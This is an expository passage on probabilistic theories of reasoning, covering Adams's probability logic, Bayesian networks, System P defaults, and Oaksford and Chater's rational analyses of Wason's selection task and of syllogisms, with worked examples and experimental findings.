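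Adams also asked what makes an argument good when its premises are uncertain. Let the uncertainty of a statement be 1 minus its probability. An argument is p-valid if, whatever the probabilities are, the uncertainty of the conclusion is never greater than the sum of the uncertainties of the premises. Adams proved that, for arguments without conditionals, the p-valid ones are exactly the valid ones. Anyone who is 0.99 certain of each of two premises can therefore be at least 0.98 certain of what follows from them. This guarantee weakens as more uncertain premises are added. In a lottery with 100 tickets and one winner, each ticket has a 0.99 probability of losing, but the probability that every ticket will lose is 0.

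For a conditional, the uncertainty is 1 − P(q|p). Suppose Ben is 0.9 certain that the car started if Ann turned the key, and 0.5 certain that she turned it. By modus ponens he concludes that the car started, and the probability of that is

P(q) = P(q|p) × P(p) + P(q|not-p) × P(not-p) = 0.9 × 0.5 + P(q|not-p) × 0.5

The premises do not determine how likely the car was to start if Ann did not turn the key. That probability could be anything from 0 to 1, so P(q) lies between 0.45 and 0.95. The uncertainty of the conclusion is at most 0.55, and the uncertainties of the premises add up to 0.1 + 0.5 = 0.6, so the inference stays within the limit, as it does for every other choice of numbers. If Ben knows that cars hardly ever start by themselves, his answer should be close to 0.45, but he gets that from world knowledge and not from the rule.

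Modus tollens is also p-valid, but affirming the consequent and denying the antecedent are not. Affirming the consequent fails in the aviary, where four of the 100 birds are ostriches. A visitor is certain that a creature is a bird if it is an ostrich, and certain that the creature in front of her is a bird, but the probability that it is an ostrich is only 0.04. These results match those of logic, but strengthening the antecedent, the step from "if p then q" to "if p and r then q", is logically valid and not p-valid. The premise that a creature in the aviary flies if it is a bird has an uncertainty of 0.1, while the conclusion that it flies if it is a bird and an ostrich has an uncertainty of 1.

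The probability conditional is nonmonotonic, since adding a condition r to the antecedent can overturn the conclusion. This can happen however close to 1 the premise's probability is, because a million birds may include one ostrich. It can't happen when the probability is exactly 1, because if all the birds fly, so do any ostriches among them. Chaining conditionals fails for the same reason. All kiwis are birds, and almost all birds fly, but no kiwi flies.

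Adams found eight rules that yield every p-valid inference from a finite set of premises. Adding either chaining or contraposition, the step from "if p then q" to "if not-q then not-p", restores everything that the material conditional allows. People nonetheless find contraposition natural. Adams explained this by noting that it fails only when q is very probable in any case, and that speakers then tend to use other words. For example, someone who is sure that a game will go ahead says that it will go ahead even if it rains, and listeners do not infer that if the game is off, it did not rain.

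This system is nonmonotonic only inside the conditional. A p-valid argument remains p-valid when a premise is added, since another premise can only raise the uncertainty permitted in the conclusion. So "the car started" still follows from "if Ann turned the key, the car started", "Ann turned the key" and "the tank was empty". In practice, anyone who learned that the tank was empty would lose confidence in the first premise, but Adams's calculus, as he acknowledged, treats probabilities as fixed. To find out what to believe now, that person needs the probability that the car started given that Ann turned the key and the tank was empty. This can't be worked out from the probability given only that Ann turned the key, so a separate probability is needed for every combination of things the person might learn.

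### Bayesian networks

A full probability table for 30 yes-or-no propositions needs a number for each of the 2³⁰ combinations of true and false, more than a billion in all. McCarthy and Hayes were right about this when they objected to probabilities.

Judea Pearl, a computer scientist at the University of California, Los Angeles, set out a way around the problem in his 1988 book *Probabilistic Reasoning in Intelligent Systems*. In a Bayesian network, arrows run from each proposition to those that depend on it directly, usually from causes to their effects, and never lead round in a circle. The key assumption is that once we know a proposition's direct causes, nothing else bears on it except its own effects. If Ann is late for work because the car did not start, it makes no difference to her lateness whether the battery or the tank was to blame. The probability of any combination is then a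 product with one factor for each proposition:

P(x₁, x₂, …, x₃₀) = P(x₁ | direct causes of x₁) × … × P(x₃₀ | direct causes of x₃₀)

A proposition with three direct causes needs eight numbers, one for each combination of those causes being true or false. If none of the 30 propositions has more than three direct causes, the network needs at most 30 × 8 = 240 numbers.

A further assumption, the noisy-OR rule, cuts this again. Each cause has a strength w, the probability that it produces the effect when it acts alone, and the causes act independently. The effect is then absent only if every cause that is present fails to produce it:

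P(effect | the causes present) = 1 − (1 − w₁)(1 − w₂)…

Three causes now need three strengths instead of eight probabilities. One example is an old car that fails to start only if the battery is flat or the tank is empty. Each fault has a prior probability of 0.1, independent of the other, and a strength of 0.9. If both faults are present, the probability that the car fails to start is 1 − 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.99.

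| Battery | Tank | Probability of this combination | Probability that the car then fails | Probability of both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat | Empty | 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.0099 |
| Flat | Not empty | 0.09 | 0.9 | 0.081 |
| Not flat | Empty | 0.09 | 0.9 | 0.081 |
| Not flat | Not empty | 0.81 | 0 | 0 |

The last column adds up to 0.1719, the probability that the car fails. If the car fails, the probability that the battery is flat is (0.0099 + 0.081) / 0.1719, or about 0.53. Suppose Ann then finds that the tank is empty. Only the first and third rows remain, and the probability of a flat battery falls to 0.0099 / (0.0099 + 0.081), or about 0.11. The empty tank has explained away the failure, so the probability is almost back to 0.1, its value before the car failed. It stays slightly higher because a car with both faults is slightly more likely to fail than one with only an empty tank. Psychologists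 later tested whether people's judgments fall in the same way.

Systems of separate rules do badly when an effect has rival causes. In one of Pearl's examples, wet grass suggests that it rained, and a sprinkler makes grass wet. A program that chains these two rules will conclude from the sprinkler that it rained. In a Bayesian network, if the grass is known to be wet, learning that the sprinkler was on explains the wetness and makes rain less likely. The network has arrows from both rain and the sprinkler to wet grass, so it represents them as rival causes, which neither rule does alone.

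### Defaults as near-certainties

Networks require numerical probabilities, but people mostly talk in defaults such as "birds normally fly". In 1990 the computer scientists Sarit Kraus, Daniel Lehmann and Menachem Magidor proposed a set of rules for reasoning with defaults, called System P (for "preferential"). Their semantics starts from an ordering of cases by how normal they are, not from probability. "If p, normally q" holds when q is true in the most normal of the cases where p is true.

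| Rule | From | Infer |
|---|---|---|
| Reflexivity | (nothing) | If p, normally p |
| Left equivalence | If p, normally r; p and q are logically equivalent | If q, normally r |
| Right weakening | If p, normally q; q logically implies r | If p, normally r |
| And | If p, normally q; if p, normally r | If p, normally q and r |
| Or | If p, normally r; if q, normally r | If p or q, normally r |
| Cautious monotonicity | If p, normally q; if p, normally r | If p and q, normally r |

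Adams's eight rules of 1965 amount to the same system when "if p, normally q" means that P(q|p) is close to 1. A default follows from others if making their probabilities close enough to 1 guarantees that its own is as close to 1 as we like.

Cautious monotonicity illustrates the derivation. Ostriches are normally birds, and ostriches normally do not fly. If each default has an uncertainty of at most ε, then at most a share ε of ostriches fly and at least a share 1 − ε are birds. Among the ostriches that are birds, the share that fly is at most ε/(1 − ε). This bound is about 0.0101 for ε = 0.01, and it shrinks to 0 as ε does. So things that are both ostriches and birds normally do not fly, whether or not birds in general do. Default logic had left this case undecided, and Poole had to add a preference for the more specific default, but in System P that preference follows from the probabilities.

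System P is safe but weak. Suppose a reasoner knows only that birds normally fly and that Tweety is a yellow bird. She cannot conclude that Tweety flies, because cautious monotonicity would first require that birds are normally yellow. For all she knows, yellow birds are a rare flightless kind, like ostriches. People ignore the color. Pearl, Lehmann and others added principles that let a reasoner treat a property as irrelevant unless she has reason not to, but those principles go beyond what the probabilities guarantee. System P is also safe only when the defaults are nearly certain. If each default has a probability of 0.99, a reasoner who applies the And rule repeatedly may conclude that every ticket in a 100-ticket lottery will lose.

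### The cost of calculating

A network with 240 numbers is easy to store, but calculating probabilities from it can still be very hard. Cooper's proof that exact inference is NP-hard turns consistency problems into networks. Each basic statement has a probability of 0.5 and no causes. Each compound belief has its own proposition, with arrows from its parts, and a final proposition is true exactly when all the beliefs are true. The probability of the final proposition is the share of possible truth assignments to the basic statements that make every belief true, so it is above 0 exactly when the beliefs are consistent. A quick way of calculating it would therefore be a quick way of checking consistency, the same check that made default logic so slow. Limiting the number of direct causes does not help, because the construction needs only two or three for each proposition.

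Approximate answers are no easier to compute in general. Paul Dagum and Michael Luby proved in 1993 that it is NP-hard to estimate a conditional probability with an error guaranteed to be below 0.5, even though always answering 0.5 is never off by more than 0.5. To see why, suppose someone had a quick method of doing it. She could take Cooper's network and estimate the probability that the first basic statement is true, given that all the beliefs are true. She would mark the statement true if the estimate is above 0.5 and false otherwise. Because the error is below 0.5, she would never pick an impossible value. She would then do the same for the second statement, given her choice for the first, and so on to the end. If any assignment makes all the beliefs true, she will have found one, and she can check it quickly.

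These results, like the consistency results, describe worst cases. Predicting effects from causes is easy, since a computer can simulate the network a few thousand times and count how often each effect occurs. Reasoning back from improbable evidence is harder. If a doctor has observed 20 symptoms and only one simulated patient in 10²⁰ has all of them, counting would take far too many simulations. Pearl gave a fast exact method for networks with at most one path between any two propositions. Other networks take longer the more densely connected they are, and for dense ones the time grows exponentially.

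Bayesian networks need knowledge in which each proposition depends directly on few others. Without a shortcut like noisy-OR, a proposition with 20 direct causes needs more than a million numbers. Fodor had argued that any belief may turn out to bear on any other. A defender of networks can answer that most of this bearing is indirect, so that a fact about botany bears on astronomy through a chain of intermediate propositions, each with only a few arrows. That is plausible for cars and batteries. But whoever builds the network has to choose its propositions and arrows, and to choose well they must already know what is relevant to what.

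## The selection task and syllogisms explained by probability, 1994 to 1999

Laboratory puzzles usually mention only two or three properties, so psychologists could test whether people reason in line with probability long before anyone could put world knowledge into a Bayesian network. Oaksford and Chater chose the selection task, in which people test a rule about cards, and syllogisms, an ancient form of argument. People regularly depart from logic on both.

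Chater and Oaksford took their method, rational analysis, from the psychologist John Anderson, who set it out in 1990. It explains behaviour as a good solution to a problem people face in their everyday environment. The theorist specifies the goal of the behaviour, describes the environment in which people normally pursue it, and assumes as little as possible about the limits of the mind. She then derives the best behaviour from these assumptions and compares it with what people do. If the two disagree, she revises her assumptions and repeats the process. A theorist who can change the goal and the environment at will can make almost any behaviour look sensible, so a rational analysis is convincing only if its assumptions have independent support or it predicts something nobody had looked for.

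### Wason's four cards

Peter Wason, a psychologist at University College London, devised the selection task in 1966. The experimenter lays out four cards and explains that each has a letter on one side and a number on the other. The visible sides show A, K, 2 and 7. Participants say which cards they must turn over to find out whether the rule "if there is a vowel on one side, there is an even number on the other" is true. If the rule is written as "if p then q", the A is the p card, the K is not-p, the 2 is q and the 7 is not-q.

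By logic, the right choice is A and 7. The rule is false only if some card combines a vowel with an odd number, and neither the K nor the 2 could turn out to be such a card. The same choice follows from the philosopher Karl Popper's view that observations can refute a general law but never confirm one. Few participants make it. Johnson-Laird and Wason reported these figures in 1970:

| Cards chosen | Share of participants |
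|---|---|
| p and q | 46% |
| p alone | 33% |
| p, q and not-q | 7% |
| p and not-q (the logical choice) | 4% |

In a 1969 version of the selection task, Wason questioned participants about the cards, drew their attention to the not-q card, and turned it over to show a p on the back. Even then, only 42% ended up choosing just p and not-q. Philosophers have cited the selection task more than any other experiment as evidence that people are irrational.

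### What a card is worth

Oaksford and Chater (1994), in *A Rational Analysis of the Selection Task as Optimal Data Selection*, argued that participants treat the cards as experiments and choose the ones they are likely to learn most from, rather than looking for a refutation. Statisticians already had a theory of how to do this, optimal data selection, in which the best experiment is the one expected to reduce uncertainty the most.

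One of their examples is the hypothesis that eating tripe makes people sick. Asking a tripe eater how he feels is useful whatever he answers. Asking a sick person whether he has eaten tripe is useful too, since a yes would support the hypothesis. Questioning people who feel well is less useful. Hardly anyone eats tripe, so nearly all of them will say they have not eaten any, whether or not tripe is harmful.

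To make this exact, suppose that a participant considers two hypotheses. If q depends on p, every card with a p has a q on the other side. If p and q are independent, the two sides have nothing to do with each other. Suppose also that p is on 10% of cards and q on 20%, whichever hypothesis is true. Among 100 cards, she should then expect these numbers:

| Hypothesis | p and q | p and not-q | not-p and q | not-p and not-q |
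|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dependence | 10 | 0 | 10 | 80 |
| Independence | 2 | 8 | 18 | 72 |

Her uncertainty about the hypotheses, in bits, is

P(dependence) × log₂(1/P(dependence)) + P(independence) × log₂(1/P(independence))

This is 1 bit when she thinks the two are equally likely and 0 when she is sure of one of them. The value of turning the p card is then as follows.

1. She starts with a probability of 0.5 for each hypothesis, so her uncertainty is 1 bit.
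2. Dependence makes a q on the back certain. Independence gives it a probability of 0.2. Overall she expects a q with a probability of 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.6.
3. If she finds a q, Bayes' theorem raises the probability of dependence to 0.5 / 0.6, or about 0.83. Her uncertainty falls to 0.65 bits.
4. If she finds a not-q, dependence is false, and her uncertainty falls to 0.
5. On average she will be left with 0.6 × 0.65 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.39 bits, so the card is worth 1 − 0.39 = 0.61 bits.

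The q card works in a similar way, although it can never refute the rule. Ten of the 20 q cards have a p on the back if the sides depend on each other, but only two do if the sides are independent. Finding a p would therefore raise the probability of dependence to 0.83, and finding a not-p would lower it to 0.36. Turning the card provides 0.15 bits of information on average. The not-q card can refute the rule, but even if the sides are independent, only eight of the 80 not-q cards have a p on the back. Turning one will almost certainly reveal a not-p, which provides very little information.

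The ranking changes when the properties are common. The table compares the example with a case in which p is on 50% of cards and q on 60%. The last column shows how often, on average, people chose each card in the 34 experiments (845 participants) that Oaksford and Chater collected.

| Card | Value when p and q are rare (bits) | Value when p and q are common (bits) | Share of people choosing it |
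|---|---|---|---|
| p | 0.61 | 0.24 | 89% |
| q | 0.15 | 0.09 | 62% |
| not-q | 0.05 | 0.31 | 25% |
| not-p | 0.01 | 0.12 | 16% |

When the properties are rare, the cards' values follow the order of people's preferences, but when they are common, the not-q card has the highest value. If the two sides are independent, half of the not-q cards then have a p on the back, so turning one over has a good chance of refuting the rule.

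These values come from a version of the model that Oaksford and Chater adopted later, in which q is equally common under both hypotheses. In 1994 they had instead fixed how common q is among the not-p cards. This gave the not-p card a value of exactly zero, which fit the data, but it also made q more common if the rule was true. Critics thought both consequences odd, and the revision removed them.

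### The rarity assumption

The account depends on the rarity assumption, which is that most rules name properties few things have. Oaksford and Chater defend it by pointing to the words in natural languages. Very few things are tables, cars or gorillas, and a word that applied to most things would give a listener little information.

Experiments by Craig McKenzie and colleagues also suggest that people tend to phrase conditionals in terms of rare events. They showed participants data on a group of university applicants in which only one person had a high test score and only that person was accepted. They then asked participants to describe the data with a sentence of the form "if ..., then ...". Most people preferred "if applicants have high SAT scores, they will be accepted" to "if applicants have low SAT scores, they will be rejected", which describes the data equally well. When most applicants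 were accepted and few had low scores, the preference reversed.

Wason's own rule fits the model less well. About a fifth of the letters of the alphabet are vowels, but half of all numbers are even. With P(p) = 0.2 and P(q) = 0.5, the not-q card is worth about 0.11 bits and the q card only about 0.03, so a participant taking the cards at face value ought to prefer the 7 to the 2. Oaksford and Chater therefore have to say that participants ignore these frequencies. In their 2003 review, *Optimal data selection*, they argue that the task leaves it unclear which letters and numbers are in play, so people fall back on what they know of rules in general. That is a reasonable guess, and one piece of evidence supports it. When they fitted the model to the 34 experiments, the best average values were 0.22 for P(p) and 0.27 for P(q). Anderson had found nearly the same values, 0.25 for a cause and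 0.27 for an effect, when he modelled how people judge causes, which is a quite different task.

### Experiments that varied the probabilities

If people assume that p and q are rare only because they lack better information, telling them how common p and q are should change their choices. Kris Kirby published the first experiments of this kind in 1994. He described a computer that printed cards with a number on one side and a plus or minus sign on the other, and he varied how many of the numbers the rule covered. In one experiment, the share of participants choosing not-q rose from 40% when p covered one number in 100 to 61% when it covered 90.

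Kirby had predicted this rise because the chance of finding a violation was greater. But the choice of not-p also rose, from 17% to 38%, and the choice of p fell from 91% to 80%. A person who wants only to catch violations has no reason to turn the not-p card, since it cannot violate the rule. The revised model of optimal data selection predicts all three changes, provided that q becomes more common along with p, as it must if a rule with few exceptions is to be true. The model fit the data acceptably in six of Kirby's eight conditions.

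In 1997 Oaksford, Chater and two colleagues varied how common q was. They gave participants a stack of q cards and a stack of not-q cards and let them take as many as they wanted from each to test a rule. The more common q was, the fewer q cards and the more not-q cards people took. To check whether people simply preferred the smaller stack, the experimenters dealt ten cards from each pack so that the piles looked the same size, and they got the same result.

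Oaksford, Chater and Becki Grainger returned to the original four cards in 1999, with mixed success. In one experiment they used everyday rules, such as "if a person is a politician then they are privately educated". Choices moved in the predicted direction, but participants never chose not-q more often than q. In another, the results for two kinds of rule were the reverse of what the model predicted. The experimenters attributed this to the content of the rules, one of which was that Conservative members of parliament vote Labour. They suggested that participants compared this absurd rule with its opposite rather than with independence, and the model fitted well once they changed the rival hypothesis. The revision is plausible, but they made it after the model had failed to predict the result, and a rational analysis makes such revisions easy.

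Klaus Oberauer and colleagues reported in 1999 that two of their three experiments showed no effect of probability, and concluded that optimal data selection does not explain the task. In those two experiments they had told participants about a pack of 1,000 cards, then a smaller random sample from it, then four cards from the sample. Oaksford and Chater replied that participants may not have assumed that the sample resembled the pack. Oaksford and Moira Wakefield tested this in 2003 with the same materials but without the extra sampling step. They also showed participants 40 cards one at a time so that they saw the frequencies directly, and the predicted effects appeared.

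These experiments give good evidence that people's choices depend on how common p and q are, but weaker evidence for the exact values in the model. When an experimenter states the probabilities, people behave as if the low ones were higher and the high ones lower. Oaksford and Chater attribute this to a lifelong expectation that named properties are rare, which a few minutes of instruction cannot remove. That expectation would explain why high probabilities have too little effect, but it does not obviously explain why people overestimate the low ones.

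### Rules with "not", and rules to enforce

In the selection task, when the rule is "if there is an A on one side, there is not a 2 on the other", many people choose the A and the 2, which is the logical answer. Jonathan Evans had explained this as matching, in which people pick the cards that the rule names and overlook the word "not". Oaksford and Chater explain it by rarity. Far more cards lack a 2 than have one, so the rule's consequent, q, is common, and the not-q card, the 2, becomes useful to turn over. It remains unsettled which explanation is better. When Oaksford and Chater fitted their model and a mental-models account with a matching effect to six such experiments, a statistical test rejected both overall, by almost the same margin.

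People also do much better on rules about what somebody must do, such as "if a person is drinking beer, then the person must be over 21". Most choose the beer drinker and the 19-year-old, p and not-q. Nobody doubts the rule here, and the participant's job is to catch offenders, so Oaksford and Chater valued each card by its utility instead of its information. They assigned a utility of 5 to catching an offender and −0.1 to checking anybody. With these values, only the beer drinker and the 19-year-old were worth checking.

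Another of Kirby's experiments supports this treatment. He added a 12-year-old and a 4-year-old, who are less likely than the 19-year-old to be drinking beer, and told some participants that they could lose their job for bothering an innocent customer. Without the warning, 86% checked the 19-year-old and 71% the 4-year-old. With it, 81% checked the 19-year-old and 39% the 4-year-old. A purely logical account does not predict this difference, since all three customers are not-q.

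### Is information the right thing to maximize?

Evans and Over (1996), in *RATIONALITY IN THE SELECTION TASK*, accepted a broadly probabilistic approach but objected to measuring information gain as a reduction in uncertainty. Suppose someone gives a hypothesis a probability of 0.25 and new evidence raises it to 0.75. She has learned a great deal, but her uncertainty is 0.81 bits both before and after, so by this measure she has gained nothing. If evidence lowers the probability from 0.9 to 0.5, her gain is negative.

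Oaksford and Chater (1996), in *Rational explanation of the selection task*, replied that an equivalent measure avoids the problem. It scores the distance between the old probabilities and the new:

P(H|data) × log₂(P(H|data)/P(H)), added up over the hypotheses H

The change from 0.25 to 0.75 now scores about 0.79 bits, and no change can score below 0. The two measures disagree for a single outcome, but their averages over all the outcomes of turning a card are always equal. Participants must choose before seeing any outcome, so they need only the average. The reply settles this point because every value in the table of cards stays the same.

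Evans and Over also noticed that Kirby had told his participants that the computer sometimes made errors. A rule without exceptions was therefore false from the start, which left participants nothing to test. Oaksford and Chater conceded this and gave the model a parameter for exceptions, the probability that a p card lacks a q, which they usually set at 0.1.

The psychologist Karl Christoph Klauer raised a different objection in 1999. People test hypotheses to act on them, and mistakes have consequences. Someone who wonders whether the village well causes cholera has much more to fear from wrongly dismissing the idea than from wrongly accepting it. Klauer therefore argued that the proper standard is decision theory, under which people choose evidence to keep the expected loss from errors and testing low. He argued that maximizing information does not guarantee this.

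Chater and Oaksford replied that both standards are legitimate, and that decision theory applies where the situation makes the costs clear. A rule about letters and numbers has no obvious costs. On Klauer's approach, people who disbelieve a rule should choose not-q more often than q, but on the information account belief does not change the order of the cards. Klauer cited several studies in his favour, but Chater and Oaksford pointed out that these had varied how many exceptions a rule had, not how strongly people believed it. For example, many parents firmly believe that walking home from school raises a child's risk of abduction, although almost no child who walks home is abducted. Two sets of experiments had varied belief itself. In one, by David Green and David Over, 55.3% chose not-q when they believed the rule and 54.9% when they did not. In the other, Oaksford, Chater and Grainger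 found differences of less than five percentage points. On abstract rules, the evidence favours the information account.

### Four cards, or a whole pack?

Wason raised a more basic objection with Oaksford and Chater in 1995, that the rule concerns only the four cards on the table. If so, it makes no difference how common vowels are elsewhere, the q card can't show that the rule is false, and the logical answer is right. Oaksford and Chater accept this, but deny that participants understand the task that way. They observe that nobody states scientific laws about four objects. They also cite a 1971 experiment in which participants could see both sides of all four cards, and only one in 30 described them with a conditional.

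These are fair points about how people use "if". They also argue, less convincingly, that participants cannot be thinking of just four cards, because they would then choose p and not-q. This assumes that participants reason well, which is the point in dispute. In 1998 David Moshman and Molly Geil found that groups solve the task far more often than individuals do. Oaksford and Chater suggest that discussion leads people to take the rule as one about the four cards. But it may equally lead them to see a mistake, and we cannot tell which explanation is right from their choices alone.

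### Mental models and the selection task

The theory of mental models explains the choices much as it explains why people find modus tollens hard. People who consider only the model with both p and q turn p, or p and q if they also take the rule to hold in reverse. Only those who consider the other possibilities too turn not-q. Mental-logic theories allow the same four selections: p; p and q; p and not-q; or all four cards.

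In 2003 Oaksford and Chater compared these theories with their own on the 34 experiments, giving each model two adjustable quantities. The information model passed a statistical test of fit over all the experiments together. The logical theories failed, even though Oaksford and Chater had relaxed those theories' prediction that everyone turns the p card, which about 11% of people do not. The comparison is not very decisive, because two adjustable quantities make it fairly easy to fit the four percentages in each experiment, and the function that turned information into choices came from earlier data on the same task.

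Green and Over produced more direct evidence in 1997 by asking how many patients people would want to examine to test whether a disease causes a raised temperature. Around 70% wanted to see some patients of all four kinds, but more of those with the disease (p) and those with a raised temperature (q) than of the other two kinds. This pattern fits a theory in which each kind of evidence has a value on a continuous scale, but it matches none of the four selections that the logical theories allow.

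In 2018 Marco Ragni, Ilir Kola and Johnson-Laird answered with an analysis of 228 experiments. In their theory, people intuitively choose cards that match the hypothesis, but choose possible counterexamples when they deliberate. They stressed that people choose cards in combinations. In 99 of the experiments, the selections were significantly more alike than in 10,000 simulations in which participants chose each card independently. They found that people who got feedback over repeated trials moved from matching cards to counterexamples. They concluded that these results ruled out most of 15 rival theories, and that mental models fitted the data better than the one that remained.

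The point about combinations is a stronger objection to the 2003 comparison, which treated each card as a separate choice, than to the 1994 paper. The 1994 paper showed that if people differ in how common they think p and q are, the values of some cards rise and fall together. Its model correctly predicted that people who choose p tend to choose q and avoid not-q, and all six of its predictions about pairs of cards for the ordinary rule were in the right direction. The effect of feedback is harder for Oaksford and Chater to explain, because a participant who learns over several trials to look for counterexamples seems to be discovering what the experimenter wanted all along.

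### Syllogisms

The probabilistic account's success on the selection task did little to threaten mental logic, because Lance Rips had said that choosing evidence was not a deductive task, and Oaksford and Chater agreed. To test the two theories fairly, they needed a task that everyone regarded as logical. In *The Probability Heuristics Model of Syllogistic Reasoning* (1999), Chater and Oaksford turned to the syllogism, which made up nearly the whole of logic from Aristotle to the nineteenth century.

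A syllogism has two premises that share a middle term, such as "some bakers are athletes" and "no bakers are chemists". The conclusion relates the two end terms, here athletes and chemists. Each premise takes one of four forms, with "all", "some", "no" or "some ... not", and the terms can be arranged in four ways, so there are 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 pairs of premises. Only 22 of them have a valid conclusion in modern logic. People do well on many of these 22, but they also confidently draw conclusions from pairs that have no valid one.

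Chater and Oaksford gave each form a probabilistic meaning, and did the same for "most" and "few". In the table, Δ is a small number. "Some" and "some ... not" also require that such things exist.

| Statement | Probability that an X is a Y | Information (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| All X are Y | exactly 1 | 4.99 |
| Most X are Y | below 1, but at least 1 − Δ | 4.35 |
| Few X are Y | above 0, but at most Δ | 3.00 |
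| Some X are Y | above 0 | 1.83 |
| No X are Y | exactly 0 | 0.48 |
| Some X are not Y | below 1 | 0.05 |

The last column measures how surprising a statement would be. A statement with probability P carries log₂(1/P) bits, so less likely statements are more informative. The order again depends on rarity. For two words picked at random, such as "toupee" and "table", it is very likely that no toupees are tables, so "no" statements carry little information. By these figures, "no" is true of about 72% of pairs of properties and "some ... not" of about 97%, while "all" is true of only about 3%.

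On their account, people do not work out what follows from the premises. They use quick rules that rely on this order.

1. The min-heuristic: give the conclusion the same form as the less informative premise.
2. Entailment: as a second choice, take a weaker statement that the first makes probable. "All" suggests "some", and "no" suggests "some ... not".
3. Attachment: if the less informative premise has an end term as its subject, make that the subject of the conclusion. Otherwise use the end term from the other premise.
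4. The max-heuristic: be as confident as the more informative premise is informative.
5. Avoid conclusions with "some ... not", because they say so little.

Of the two premises about bakers, "no bakers are chemists" is the less informative, so the conclusion should begin with "no". The subject of that premise is "bakers", the middle term, so the conclusion must take its subject from the other premise. This gives "no athletes are chemists", the mistake that Johnson-Laird attributes to stopping at the first mental model. The second choice is the weaker statement "some athletes are not chemists", which is the valid conclusion. People should not be very confident, because even the more informative premise, the one with "some", is not very informative. In the experiments that Chater and Oaksford collected, 48% of people gave the valid conclusion to premises of this form, compared with 90% for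 two "all" premises arranged as in "all beekeepers are artists; all chemists are beekeepers".

### Why the quick rules work

Chater and Oaksford did not pick the min-heuristic only because it fits people's errors. They first worked out which conclusions the premises support if the statements have these probabilistic meanings. This needs one further assumption, that the end terms are related only through the middle term. For the artists, beekeepers and chemists, it gives

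P(artist|chemist) = P(artist|beekeeper) × P(beekeeper|chemist) + P(artist|not beekeeper) × P(not beekeeper|chemist)

If all beekeepers are artists and all chemists are beekeepers, the probability that a chemist is an artist is 1 × 1 + 0 = 1, so all chemists are artists. Chater and Oaksford repeated the calculation for all 144 syllogisms that can be made with the six forms, and found that 69 support a conclusion. The min-heuristic picks the right form in 54 of them and one that is too strong in 14 more. So a person who uses the heuristic will usually be right when a conclusion follows, and will go wrong mainly when none does, which is where people do go wrong.

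From "most birds fly" and "all kiwis are birds", the model concludes that most kiwis fly. Chaining conditionals in this way is invalid in Adams's logic of probability, but the model's assumption about the middle term allows it by treating kiwis like other birds. That is sensible for a reasoner who has never heard of kiwis, but anyone who knows that kiwis cannot fly knows the assumption is false, and nothing in the model corrects it. Experimenters avoid the difficulty by using terms like "bakers" and "chemists", whose connections people know little about.

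### How well the model fits

Chater and Oaksford tested the model on five earlier experiments that used all 64 syllogisms. With six adjustable parameters, its predictions correlated at 0.90 with the 320 observed percentages. When people drew a conclusion, it had one of the two predicted forms 97% of the time. Guessing would have matched about half the time, because each prediction covers two of the four possible forms. Confidence also varied as the max-heuristic predicted. People gave the min-heuristic's answer 70% of the time when the more informative premise was "all", 31% when it was "some", and less than 20% when it was "no" or "some ... not".

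People were also somewhat sensitive to logic in ways the model does not explain. Among syllogisms with an "all" premise, they gave the min-heuristic's answer 79% of the time when it was valid and 60% when it was not. For premises with "some" and "no", the most popular conclusion was the valid "some ... not", although the model ranks it second. Chater and Oaksford allow that some people check their conclusions, perhaps with mental models or formal rules. This is a substantial concession, because the older theories set out to explain that checking.

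Syllogisms with "most" and "few" were a harder test of the model. Mental-logic theories used a logic with no rules for these words, and mental-model theorists had discussed them without saying which syllogisms people would find easy. Adding them creates 80 new syllogisms, 38 of which support a conclusion, and the min-heuristic gives the right form for 32 of these. Chater and Oaksford ran two experiments on such syllogisms, one of which used "all", "most", "few" and "some ... not", and people's answers broadly followed the same heuristics. This is the best evidence for the model, because the predictions came before the data.

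The theories are difficult to tell apart using the traditional forms. In 1999 Evans and colleagues asked people about conclusions that are possible but do not follow. People accepted some of these conclusions as readily as valid ones and rejected others as firmly as impossible ones. Oaksford and Chater later noted that the accepted conclusions are the ones the min-heuristic allows, and also the ones that hold in the first mental model that Johnson-Laird's program builds. They objected that nobody had explained why the program builds that model first.

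### The 2012 meta-analysis and Hattori's model

In 2012, Sangeet Khemlani and Johnson-Laird compared 12 theories of the syllogism in a meta-analysis of six studies. They credited a theory for predicting the conclusions that people often draw and for ruling out those that people rarely draw. None of the theories was adequate, including mental models and Chater and Oaksford's probability heuristics model. Khemlani and Johnson-Laird classed the latter with the heuristic theories, which describe quick, intuitive answers but not the deliberation by which some people find the right one. This agrees with Chater and Oaksford's own finding that validity had an effect their model did not explain.

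The psychologist Masasi Hattori combined the two approaches in 2016. In his model, the premises define probabilities for the possible kinds of individual, such as a baker who is an athlete but not a chemist. The reasoner imagines a small sample of individuals drawn according to these probabilities. She then looks for an informative conclusion that is true of everyone in the sample, and if she finds none, she answers that nothing follows.

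In the bakers problem, a reasoner's small sample may well contain no athlete who is a chemist, in which case she concludes that no athletes are chemists. Another person's sample may include an athlete who is a chemist, and she will answer differently. The sample is a mental model, since it consists of individuals in a possible situation, but probability determines which individuals are in it. The reasoner does not search for counterexamples, which fits evidence that most people build a single model of the premises.

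Hattori's model fitted the earlier data and two new experiments well. It also explains why people answer the same problem differently, which a fixed set of heuristics does not. The small sample is consistent with the known limits of working memory, and later theorists have proposed sampling as a general account of how people handle probabilities.

The best fits came from assuming that all the properties in a syllogism are about equally common. This assumption is natural for bakers, athletes and chemists, but not for kiwis, birds and flying things, where a useful sample would have to reflect what the reasoner knows about kiwis.

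## The 2001 argument that world knowledge selects the most plausible model

By 2001 Chater and Oaksford had probabilistic accounts of the main laboratory tasks. That year they reviewed British research on reasoning for a special issue of the *British Journal of Psychology*, comparing Johnson-Laird's mental models, Jonathan Evans's heuristics and their own use of probability. They concluded that the "key to human reasoning appears to lie in how world knowledge" supplies the most plausible model of the premises, as mental models require, picks out the most relevant information, as Evans's account requires, or settles how likely events are, as a probabilistic theory requires. All three approaches had the same gap, because nobody had explained how world knowledge does any of this.

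### Do people build more than one model?

Johnson-Laird's theory seemed the least dependent on world knowledge. If a reasoner searches thoroughly for counterexamples, it hardly matters which model she starts with, because the search will expose any conclusion that does not follow. But if she stops at one model, her conclusion depends on how she built it, as Chater and Oaksford had pointed out in their 1993 reply to Garnham.

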